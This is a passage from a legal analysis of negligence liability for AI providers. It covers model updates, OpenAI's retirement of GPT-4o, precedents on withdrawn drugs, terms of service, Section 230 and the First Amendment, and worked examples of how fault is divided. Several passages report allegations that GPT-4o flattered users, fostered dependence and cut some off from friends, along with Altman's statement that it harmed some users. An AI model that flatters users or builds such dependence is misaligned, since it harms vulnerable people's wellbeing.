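| The developer retests with a sensible range of messages and finds no problem | The provider if it knew of the weakness, otherwise possibly nobody in negligence |
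| The developer retests, sees the decline and changes nothing | The developer |
| The developer stays on a pinned version after the provider warns that it is dangerous | The developer |

Pinning protects the developer only from changes to the model itself. The provider may still alter its safety filters or the hidden instructions it adds to each request, and the pinned version will not receive improvements that could prevent an injury. A careful developer would therefore regularly run a set of test messages, even if it had received no notice.

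The provider and the application developer can settle much of this in advance by contract. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) argues that the practical difficulty is making contracts clear about who is responsible for what, not any gap in the law. The contract could set the notice period, how long the old version stays available and who must retest. Those terms would divide the cost between the two companies, but the patient could still sue whichever of them had been careless.

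## Is a provider liable for withdrawing a model people depend on?

Withdrawing a model is harder to challenge than a harmful update, because there is no new version to find fault with. The user has to complain that a company stopped selling something, which companies are usually free to do. Some users objected strongly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

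### The end of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it abruptly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, shocking many users (Dupré, 2026). The company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would monitor its usage before deciding when to retire it.

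Users kept asking for a firmer promise. In late October, they sent a large number of questions about GPT-4o during a livestream with Altman, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. He said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had the warmth users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, while the *Journal* said it could be hundreds of thousands. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. OpenAI did not give that reason in its announcement.

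More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement of GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says the model talked him out of suicide, called its retirement "evil". Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer service, where the model was still available.

Something similar had happened to Replika, a companion app made by Luka. In February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop handling Italian users' data, Luka blocked the erotic conversations that many subscribers had been having with their companions. Many distressed users posted on the app's online forum, and its moderators shared suicide-prevention resources. The next month Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

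Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) compared forum posts from before and after that change and ran experiments with users. Many users felt they had lost the companion they knew, and mourned it. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social-media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some protesters had built the model into their work and others had formed a bond with it. Having no choice was a major reason their complaints became a protest. Forum posts come from the people who care most, so neither study shows how many users became ill.

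### The right to stop, and its limit

The law of undertakings, which can turn a voluntary service into a duty of care, also governs how a person may end one. Under comment c to section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who has started helping for free may normally stop at any time and for any reason, even out of spite. But if the help has left the other person worse off than before, either because it increased the danger or because the person gave up other sources of help in reliance on it, the helper must take reasonable care to end the service safely, or continue until that is possible.

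Sections 42 and 43 of the Restatement (Third) lead to much the same result through their tests of increased risk and reliance. Like section 323, they cover only physical harm.

The US Supreme Court applied the idea to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing v United States* (1955). The light had gone out, and a tug ran aground, damaging its cargo. By five to four, the court let the claim go past the pleading stage. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it lit or warn them that it had failed. An English court reached a similar result in *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway* (1922). A railway company usually locked a pedestrian gate when trains were passing. One day it left the gate unlocked, and a train hit a man who took this to mean the line was clear.

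Both accidents happened because nobody told the victim that the protection was gone. A sailor who knows that a light is out can steer by something else, so a provider that announces the withdrawal date well in advance has already done much of what these cases require.

Many customers would also fail to show that they were worse off than before they used the model. An accountant who goes back to doing her own calculations has lost only a convenience. But a user who left a therapist because an app was marketed as a replacement has given up another source of help. Section 323 could protect that user if the app closed overnight and physical harm followed.

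There are no reports of a suit over GPT-4o's retirement, or of any court deciding a negligence claim over the withdrawal of an AI model. The closest precedents are cases involving patients who lost access to a medicine.

### Patients who lost a medicine

The plaintiffs in *Abney v. Amgen* (2006) were eight people with Parkinson's disease who had taken part in a trial of a drug delivered to the brain by an implanted pump. They believed the drug was helping them. Amgen ended the trial in September 2004, after some participants developed antibodies that might attack one of the body's own proteins and some monkeys on high doses developed brain lesions. The patients asked a court to order Amgen to keep supplying the drug to them during the lawsuit.

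The patients in *Abney v. Amgen, Inc.* (Martin, 2006) did not argue negligence. They relied on contract, a promise and an alleged duty of loyalty, and a federal appeals court thought all three arguments were likely to fail. The consent form allowed patients to continue treatment for another 24 months, but Amgen had not signed it. Any assurances had come from the university doctors running the trial, who had no authority to bind the company. The court suggested that the patients might have a better claim against the university.

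An AI user could face the same difficulty. If a therapy app's developer promises that its companion will always be there, the promise binds that developer, but a foundation model developer that promised the user nothing may decide when to retire the underlying model.

Jennifer Lacognata claimed negligence against Hospira, the only supplier of an injectable vitamin A called Aquasol A. According to Fierce Pharma's *Federal case over drug shortage comes to an end*, she alleged that Hospira had let the drug run out and that she went blind in one eye as a result. A federal judge in Florida dismissed her suit in 2012. Bexis (2012), a blogger who writes from the drug industry's side, quotes the judge's finding that no legal authority required a manufacturer to keep supplying a patient it knew relied on its drug. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal in a single paragraph (*Lacognata v. Hospira,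 Inc*, 2013).

Lacognata also said that Hospira had promised to keep the drug on back order. The judge found that promise too vague, and noted that she had not alleged giving up any other treatment because of it. That was a contract claim, but section 323 would have required that fact too. A future claimant who can show that she gave up an alternative would have a stronger case.

The third dispute, *Hochendoner v. Genzyme*, concerned a drug for Fabry disease, an inherited condition that can cause strokes and kidney failure. Genzyme was the only American supplier. After a virus contaminated its plant in 2009, it rationed the drug, giving existing patients 30% of the recommended dose for the rest of that year and newly diagnosed patients none. Woodlock (2015), in *Adamo, et al. v. Genzyme Corporation, et al*, dismissed the patients' tort claims because he found no case in any of the states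 involved that required a company to make enough of a drug to meet demand.

The appeals court did not decide that question. It rejected most of the claims because the patients had not described specific injuries of their own, according to Justia's *Hochendoner v. Genzyme Corp* (2016). It let one patient, James Mooney, continue because he alleged that the diluted doses themselves had caused severe allergic reactions. Courthouse News reports the court's view that Genzyme could be responsible for the safety of any drug it did supply. In 2024 the same court let some other patients try again with more detailed allegations, but it still did not decide whether Genzyme owed them a duty.

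Mooney's claim suggests a risk for AI providers that wind a service down gradually. A provider that quietly moves users of a medical assistant to a cheaper, less accurate model during the service's last months can be liable for that model's wrong answers, even though it could have closed the service completely.

Federal judges decided all three of these disputes under state law, which they are reluctant to extend on their own initiative. A state's highest court has more freedom to extend it.

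### The Gilead decision

In August 2026, California's highest court had a chance to extend the law in a case against the drug company Gilead. The plaintiffs had taken an HIV medicine called TDF and alleged that it damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They accepted that TDF was not defective, but complained that Gilead had stopped work on a safer alternative, TAF, in 2004 to protect its profits from TDF, and did not bring TAF to market until 2015. The Court of Appeal had allowed the negligence claim.

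The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision six to one, ending thousands of claims, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules*. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, doubted that a manufacturer could be negligent towards people injured by a product with no defect, but left that question open. He held that even if manufacturers owed those people a duty of care, the *Rowland* factors justified an exception. In 2004 Gilead had tested TAF against TDF on only 30 people for two weeks. Whether the delay harmed anyone depended on later trials, government approval and what each doctor chose to prescribe.

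Much of this reasoning does not apply to a withdrawn model. GPT-4o was finished and in daily use, so a court would not have to guess whether it would ever have reached the public. But OpenAI would certainly still cite the case, because Groban also worried about juries second-guessing how companies divide their research budgets. Asking a jury to decide how long a company should keep paying to run an old model raises the same worry.

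Users could cite a different passage, in which Groban repeated the Californian rule that a defendant owes a duty when its "entire conduct" created a risk or left the plaintiff worse off. The patients in the medicine cases were already ill when they first took the drug, but chatbot users may have become dependent because of the product. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to build that dependence. If a user proved this, a crisis after the withdrawal would be a late effect of the design.

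A GPT-4o supporter who says the model did him nothing but good is therefore in much the same position as Lacognata, who lost something valuable that nobody had a duty to keep supplying. He would have a better claim if he said the model had cut him off from his friends before it was withdrawn, but then he would have to describe the model he misses as harmful.

### Grief over a lost companion

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. Most grieving users suffer no physical harm, so they could recover damages only under a rule that compensates emotional harm without physical injury.

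Section 46 of the Restatement (Third) covers severe emotional harm that a defendant causes intentionally or recklessly by extreme and outrageous conduct. Ending a product with two weeks' notice and an apologetic blog post falls far short of extreme and outrageous conduct. A company that threatened deletion to frighten lonely users into buying a more expensive plan might come closer.

Section 47 allows a claim for serious emotional harm caused by carelessness in two situations. One is where the defendant put the claimant in immediate danger of bodily harm. The other is where the harm occurred in one of a short list of activities in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress, such as handling a dead body or delivering news of a death. A claimant could argue that running a companion app belongs on the list because the company sells emotional attachment. Under a related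 California rule, a defendant may be liable if it took on a duty whose object was the claimant's emotional condition. Luka sold Replika as a companion, so that argument would be stronger for its users than for people who grew fond of a general assistant.

Courts would probably be cautious about finding a duty. Groban noted that emotional distress can be uncertain or difficult to verify, which counts against a duty under *Rowland*. Californian law does not compensate owners for their grief when a vet's carelessness kills their pet. In *McMahon v Craig* (2009), a state appeals court refused a woman damages for distress and loss of companionship after her dog died. It would be odd for courts to award such damages for the loss of a chatbot when they refuse them for the loss of a pet.

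English law restricts claims even for a recognised psychiatric illness. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire* (1991), relatives of people caught in the fatal crush at the Hillsborough football ground sued the police. The House of Lords rejected their claims, holding that such a claimant needs a close tie of love and affection with the victim and must have been present at the event or its immediate aftermath. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), two girls watched their father collapse and die of a heart attack 14 months after a hospital allegedly missed his heart disease. The Supreme Court held by six to one that they had no claim because they had not witnessed an accident.

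Those limits apply to people who suffer because another person was hurt or endangered, and the law does not treat an AI model as a person. A closer English precedent may be *Attia v British Gas* (1988), in which a woman came home to find her house on fire after the company's fitters had worked there. The Court of Appeal held that she could in principle recover for psychiatric illness caused by seeing the fire. But British Gas plainly owed her a duty not to burn down her house, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber does not own GPT-4o.

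The claimant would also have to prove a recognised psychiatric illness, such as depression, and show that the withdrawal caused it. Prolonged grief disorder, recently added to psychiatric manuals, applies only after a person has died, so it would not qualify. Causation could be hard to prove, because someone who relied on a chatbot every day may well have been unwell already.

### Businesses that built on the model

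A business usually loses only money when a provider withdraws a model, so the economic loss rule is an obstacle to a negligence claim. In litigation over diet drugs in 2012, doctors who ran weight-loss clinics sued over income they had lost when the drugs left the market. According to Bexis, the court held that the doctors had no legally protected interest in the manufacturer's continuing to sell the drugs, and that the economic loss rule barred their claims anyway.

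Contracts matter far more than negligence law here. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers had until 3 April 2026 to use GPT-4o inside custom assistants they had built in ChatGPT, seven weeks longer than other users. After that, the assistants moved automatically to the closest newer model. A firm that did nothing kept a working assistant, but it might behave differently from the version the firm had tested. OpenAI also promised advance notice before retiring models from its developer service, but that page gives no notice period.

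If a contract has no end date and no notice period, English courts will often imply a term requiring reasonable notice. American sales law has a similar rule for goods, which a judge might apply to hosted software by analogy. The length of notice would depend largely on how long a competent customer needs to choose and test a replacement. A notice period gives customers little protection if the provider runs out of money before it ends.

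A business without a useful contract term may try promissory estoppel, which enforces some promises that are not contracts. Under the version Martin applied in *Abney*, the company must have made a promise that it should expect people to act on in a definite and substantial way. The promise must have led them to do so, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. Altman's assurance in October would probably fail the first requirement, because "at least for now" does not commit anyone to a date. A written statement that a particular version will stay available for a year is much stronger.

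Suppose a provider makes that written promise, an application developer spends $60,000 adapting its product to the version, and the provider retires the version after three months.

60,000 × 9 / 12 = 45,000 dollars of work wasted

A judge can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which here might be the $45,000 but not the profit the developer hoped to make. An English business could not bring this claim, because under *Combe v Combe* (1951) promissory estoppel can be used to defend against a lawsuit but not to bring one.

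The position changes if the withdrawal leads to bodily injury. A hospital that dismissed its night radiologists because it had scan-reading software cannot replace them in an evening. If the developer switches the software off without warning and a patient's stroke goes unnoticed until morning, the patient can argue under section 43 that the hospital's reliance put her in danger. She would have a simpler claim against the hospital, which should have planned for the software to fail. If the developer had given six months' notice, she would probably have no claim against the developer.

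### Keeping a model that may be dangerous

The families suing OpenAI think it withdrew GPT-4o far too late. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project has brought several of the cases, criticises the company in *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) for restoring the model in August 2025 and then profiting from it by offering it only to subscribers. Many users were angry that OpenAI withdrew the model at all. Drug companies face both kinds of complaint, according to the defence lawyer Eric Alexander, who calls them "stop selling" and "keep selling" theories and finds it absurd that both might succeed.

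Companies have a well-established duty not to supply defective products but almost no duty to keep supplying good ones. A provider with serious evidence that its model is dangerous should therefore withdraw it, and faces little risk of liability for doing so. Amgen's handling of the Parkinson's trial is a useful example. Amgen asked eight outside specialists whether to let the patients keep the drug, and seven advised against it. A record of such advice makes it hard to argue that a decision was careless.

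OpenAI is more exposed to liability for the six months it kept GPT-4o available after bringing it back. Altman's October statement that the model was harming some users is good evidence of what the company knew, and anyone the model injured after that date will probably rely on it. Groban listed knowing of a hidden danger and profiting from a risk the defendant created among the things that make conduct blameworthy. The rule against using later safety measures to prove negligence might keep the retirement out of evidence, but it would not exclude the decision to restore the model, because that decision did not make the model safer for anyone to use.

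OpenAI can answer that removing the model abruptly was itself dangerous, as the reaction in August suggested, and that restoring it gave people time to adjust. It did say that some subscribers needed longer to move their work to newer models. That explanation is convincing for a few weeks of continued access, but harder to accept for six months with no announced end date, since people who expect to keep a model have no reason to prepare for losing it.

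### What a careful ending would involve

One comparison is with American doctors, who may stop treating a patient but must give enough notice for the patient to find someone else. In *Ricks v Budge* (1937), a doctor refused to go on treating a man's badly infected hand because of an unpaid bill, and the Utah Supreme Court held that a jury could find he had abandoned his patient. An app sold as therapy is the closest AI equivalent, and its provider should probably help users find other care before it closes. The provider of a general assistant would need to do less, such as announcing a clear closing date, letting users save old conversations and giving information about crisis services to users who say they cannot cope.

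OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 would have failed that modest standard, because users had no date to prepare for. When it retired the model in 2026, it gave 15 days' notice. Users of two GPT-5 models retired on the same day had about three months, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Yet the users known to be most attached were those who had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI could reply that these users had known since August that the model would not last. Retiring it the day before Valentine's Day was an avoidable mistake, because some users considered themselves to be in a relationship with it.

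More notice is not always safer, because a dangerous model keeps harming people during the notice period. As an invented example, suppose that a model has 100,000 users, that an overnight shutdown would lead 10 of them to serious self-harm, and that a month's notice would prevent five of those cases. Suppose also that the model itself seriously harms two users each month.

100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 people harmed by an overnight shutdown

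10 ÷ 2 = 5 of them protected by a month's notice

100,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2 people harmed by the model during that month

The notice protects three more people than it harms. If the model harmed one user in 20,000 each month, it would harm five people during the notice, as many as the notice protects. If the model is more dangerous than that, the provider should switch it off at once and put its effort into helping the people who lose it.

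Tapering, such as shortening conversations week by week, might reduce the shock of losing a model. Doctors taper some medicines because stopping suddenly causes physical symptoms, but a chatbot that flatters its users could leave them more attached if it is withdrawn slowly. A court is unlikely to require tapering until there is evidence that it works. A provider could do more good by adding stronger safeguards to the old model for its last few weeks, even if some users complain that it no longer feels the same.

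## What can bar a claim, and how is the loss divided?

A claimant who can prove negligence may still recover nothing if she accepted terms that exclude the claim or if federal law protects the defendant. If nothing bars the claim, the court often has to divide the loss among her and several companies, some of which may be unable to pay.

### Terms of service

Anyone who opens an account with an AI provider accepts its terms. These usually exclude liability for some losses, cap what the provider will pay for the rest, and require the user to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American users did all three, with a cap of $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater.

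In England such clauses do little to stop a claim for injury. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and unfair terms do not bind consumers. An arbitration clause is automatically unfair if the consumer is claiming £5,000 or less. Business customers get less protection, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a provider to exclude liability for money they lose through its negligence if the exclusion is reasonable. The new EU directive prevents manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to an injured person.

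American law gives providers more room to limit their liability. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital admitted a patient only after he signed away any negligence claim. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because patients need hospitals and cannot bargain with them. A chatbot provider would argue that nobody needs its product in the same way, which is convincing for a general assistant but much less so for an app sold as therapy. California courts also refuse to enforce releases for gross negligence, and in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury.

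Arbitration clauses are harder to escape, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce most of them. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine, using AI, confused him with a convicted terrorist with almost the same name. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland paused his suit so that the dispute could go to arbitration. An arbitrator can award damages, but there is no jury, the hearing is usually private and the decision sets no precedent. If many claimants end up in arbitration, the law on AI harm will develop more slowly.

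Children can generally cancel their contracts, though a provider may still try to enforce one. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character Technologies had insisted on arbitration and a $100 limit on its liability because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

A provider's terms do not bind people who never accepted them, so OpenAI cannot use its terms against the families of people killed at Tumbler Ridge or against Nippon Life. In California a wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives, so an arbitration clause that only the user accepted generally does not bind them. A valid release by the user may still defeat their claim, because it removes the duty the provider would have breached. OpenAI's terms also do not bind the eight states suing it. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' allegations resemble those that Meta settled with state attorneys general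 in August 2026.

A company further up the supply chain may also be unable to rely on the terms. Microsoft, which does not run ChatGPT, failed to force a proposed class action by ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

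Section 230 protects a forum's owner if a teenager posts dangerous advice there, but it may not protect OpenAI if ChatGPT generates the same advice, because it is hard to name another person who created it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect a company whose AI produced the words, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v Google* (2023), though the court did not rule on AI.

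Providers can argue that Section 230 protects them because the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training data. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring argue that the protection covers generative AI, citing the Supreme Court's description in *Taamneh* of recommendation algorithms as passive and indifferent to content. The analogy is weak because *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, and Twitter's algorithm delivered posts that its users had already written.

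Courts have also denied Section 230 protection to companies that merely assembled other people's data. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that LiveRamp, a data company, was partly responsible for creating the dossiers sold on its marketplace. Goldman objects to removing protection for merely "shaping" content, but a chatbot that composes new sentences does more than that. A provider has a better argument for protection when its system copies web text word for word.

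The most relevant ruling on generative AI is *Bouck v Meta*, which a federal court in California decided in March 2026. The plaintiffs blamed Meta for scam advertisements on its platforms, some allegedly made with its AI tools. The court found it plausible that Meta had itself created the versions of ads whose text or images its algorithm chose on its own. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call that conclusion unprecedented. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the court assumed the allegations were true, and that the ruling binds no other court.

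AI companies have sometimes not raised Section 230 as a defence. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Character.AI had not done so, and took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson was more cautious in July 2026, writing that recent cases suggest courts are growing reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

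Plaintiffs suing social networks had to find a way around Section 230, because other users wrote the harmful posts. They argued that the companies had designed their products carelessly, whatever the posts said. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that claims about design and safety features have sometimes gone ahead, while claims that treat a service as a publisher still meet strong defences. In March 2026, the design argument produced verdicts against Meta on consecutive days. A New Mexico case ended with $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and the next day the Los Angeles jury found for K.G.M.

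Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that the same approach will work against OpenAI. It notes that the company publishes details of how it filters and adjusts its models' outputs, which makes it hard for OpenAI to claim to be a neutral conduit. Someone suing over a chatbot's own words may not need the design argument to overcome Section 230, but that argument could help a great deal against a First Amendment defense.

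### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Since *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), that limit has also applied to damages awarded by state courts. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, the First Amendment could bar a family's claim for damages over its messages.

In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. He thinks this would defeat most negligence claims unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Under *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), incitement means speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A chatbot's reply to a lonely teenager would almost never meet that test.

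*Herceg v Hustler* (1987) shows how strong this defence can be. A 14-year-old boy died after trying a dangerous sexual practice described in a magazine article. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict against the publisher because the article was not incitement. In *Rice v Paladin* (1997), however, another appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers.

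The California Supreme Court rejected the free speech defence in *Weirum*, the radio contest case, because the defence does not excuse causing physical injury merely by using words to do it. Doctors, auditors and surveyors also do much of their harm through words, and courts have long held them liable for it. A claimant who relied on a chatbot's medical or tax advice could therefore argue that hers is an ordinary claim about bad advice.

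It is also unclear whose speech a chatbot's output would be. Nobody at the company chose the words, though users may have their own right to receive them. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. No ruling on the same defence has been reported in the Florida State University litigation.

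Claims about design should be the least vulnerable to this defence. A jury can find that a company carelessly failed to check users' ages or alert parents without condemning any particular message. The defence will be harder to avoid if the alleged defect is a tendency to produce certain answers.

### Federal law that displaces state claims

US federal law overrides state law where Congress says so or where the two conflict. This already affects some medical AI. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose catheter burst during heart surgery could not sue under state law over its design, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a full review. The Court had allowed claims in *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996) over a device that reached the market by a quicker route, based on its similarity to an existing product. Most AI tools for reading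 scans use the quicker route, so federal law probably would not bar the scan patient's claim.

No general federal statute displaces negligence claims against AI companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot abolish state tort law.

Congress has considered several drafts:

- A House draft of June 2026 would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it would probably not count as targeting AI.
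- Senate negotiators want a federal duty of care for AI companies and power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Its effect on claimants would depend on whether they could sue for a breach of the federal duty.
- A House Democrat has proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

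### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026, and it is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature illustrates the concern with an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, whose makers then say that its independence absolves them.

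Defendants keep their other defences, and may also point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer cannot argue that the model acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have expected what the model did. Much the same evidence could support both arguments, so judges will have to watch how lawyers use it. The plaintiff must still prove that somebody was careless.

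The rule matters most for proximate cause and dividing fault. A defendant cannot present the AI as an independent actor that broke the chain of causation, and it would be hard to justify giving the AI a share of fault on the jury's verdict form. English law reaches a similar position without a statute, because an AI has no legal personality. The same logic appears in hacking law, where Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the law forbids.

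### Colorado's rule on sharing fault

Colorado's governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 replacing the state's earlier AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care.

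Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract between developer and deployer cannot make one pay for the other's violations, though either may buy insurance.

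These rules apply only to claims of unlawful discrimination, so they would not help the scan patient or a family suing over a chatbot. The act gives individuals no new right to sue. It could still be a useful model, and its record-keeping rules may produce evidence for other claims. Developers must tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep records for three years. Developers' records must include version identifiers and change logs, which an expert would need to find out whether an update caused an injury.

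### Dividing a million-dollar loss

Suppose a man asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether he can take two medicines together. It says yes, he ignores the packet's warning against combining them, and his kidneys fail. His loss is $1,000,000. The jury puts 40% of the fault on him, 45% on the pharmacy as deployer, and 15% on the application developer that built the chatbot.

Under pure comparative fault, which California adopted in *Li v Yellow Cab* (1975), he loses only his own share.

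1,000,000 × (1 − 0.40) = 600,000 dollars

1,000,000 × 0.45 = 450,000 dollars from the pharmacy

1,000,000 × 0.15 = 150,000 dollars from the developer

Most American states add a cut-off. Under a 51% bar, a claimant who is 51% or more to blame recovers nothing. Florida, whose law governed *Garcia*, changed from the pure rule to a similar bar for most negligence claims in 2023. Under an older, harsher rule, being even 1% to blame can defeat a claim. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man riding fast through Derby at dusk hit a pole that someone had left across the road, and lost his claim because he had been careless himself. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. keep versions of that rule.

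| Rule | He is 40% at fault | He is 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| Bar at 51% | $600,000 | Nothing |
| Old all-or-nothing rule | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the 51% bar, a plaintiff with $1 million in damages would recover $500,000 if he were 50% at fault and nothing if he were 51% at fault. Providers therefore have a strong reason to present users as reckless.

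England abolished the all-or-nothing rule in 1945, and judges now reduce damages by whatever is fair. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the UKJT expects them to do the same for AI, and says the main questions will be what kind of user the claimant was and how far they checked the output. Enyo Law adds that a private user is less likely to be found at fault than a commercial one. By that reasoning an English judge might put the man's share well below 40%, especially if the pharmacy had advertised the chatbot as a way to check medicines.

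### When the deployer cannot pay

If the pharmacy is insolvent and uninsured, state law determines who bears its $450,000 share. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share. Others apply joint and several liability, which lets the claimant collect everything he is owed from any one defendant, and that defendant can then seek contribution from the others. A few states divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant, in proportion to their fault.

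45 × 15 / (40 + 15) = 12.3 points added to the developer's 15

| Rule | Developer pays | The man bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion | $272,727 | $727,273 |
| Joint and several liability | $600,000 | $400,000 |

In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If $400,000 of the man's loss was for pain and suffering, the developer would pay $420,000.

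600,000 × 0.60 = 360,000 dollars of financial loss

400,000 × 0.15 = 60,000 dollars for pain and suffering

English law generally makes each defendant liable for the full loss when their carelessness caused the same damage, so the developer would pay the equivalent of $600,000. It could then claim contribution from the pharmacy under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but such a claim is worth little against an insolvent company, a real risk given Character.AI's bankruptcy. The EU directive also makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable.

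### Duties a deployer cannot hand over

Some deployers are liable for a contractor's carelessness as well as their own. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury at a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council had a non-delegable duty, meaning that it could pay someone else to do the work but was still responsible for ensuring that the work was done carefully. Such duties are rare. They require a vulnerable claimant, such as a pupil, patient or prisoner, who was already in the defendant's care.

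*FutureProof* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) reports that, in the UKJT's view, this duty makes a hospital liable for harm from a developer's faulty AI tool, but the hospital may seek a contribution from the developer.

A hospital might still deny liability by arguing that scan software is equipment it bought, not a contractor to which it handed over part of a patient's care. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool splintered and blinded a worker in one eye. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for a hidden defect caused by the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament later reversed that result for employees but not for patients. The hospital's argument seems weak if the software reads the scan in place of a radiologist, and stronger if it only assists one. Even under *Woodland*, the patient must usually show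 that somebody was careless.

### The squeezed middle

An application developer may have to compensate its customers without being able to recover the money from its foundation model supplier, a position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". The developer can try to disclaim liability to its customers, but it is exposed to any liability that the supplier has disclaimed and it has not.

Suppose a hospital pays a patient $600,000 and recovers all of it from the application developer under a warranty. Half of the harm was due to the model, so the application developer asks the foundation model developer for $300,000. Their contract caps liability at the previous year's fees of $30,000.

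300,000 − 30,000 = 270,000 dollars that the application developer cannot recover

A claim for contribution may not close this gap, because the 1978 Act lets companies regulate or exclude contribution by contract. An English court could strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms, though many providers' contracts choose another country's law. An application developer may therefore be better off if the patient, whom the cap does not bind, also sues the developer's supplier. The developer can also reduce the gap by matching the caps in its two contracts or by buying insurance.

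### What jurors do with blame for the AI

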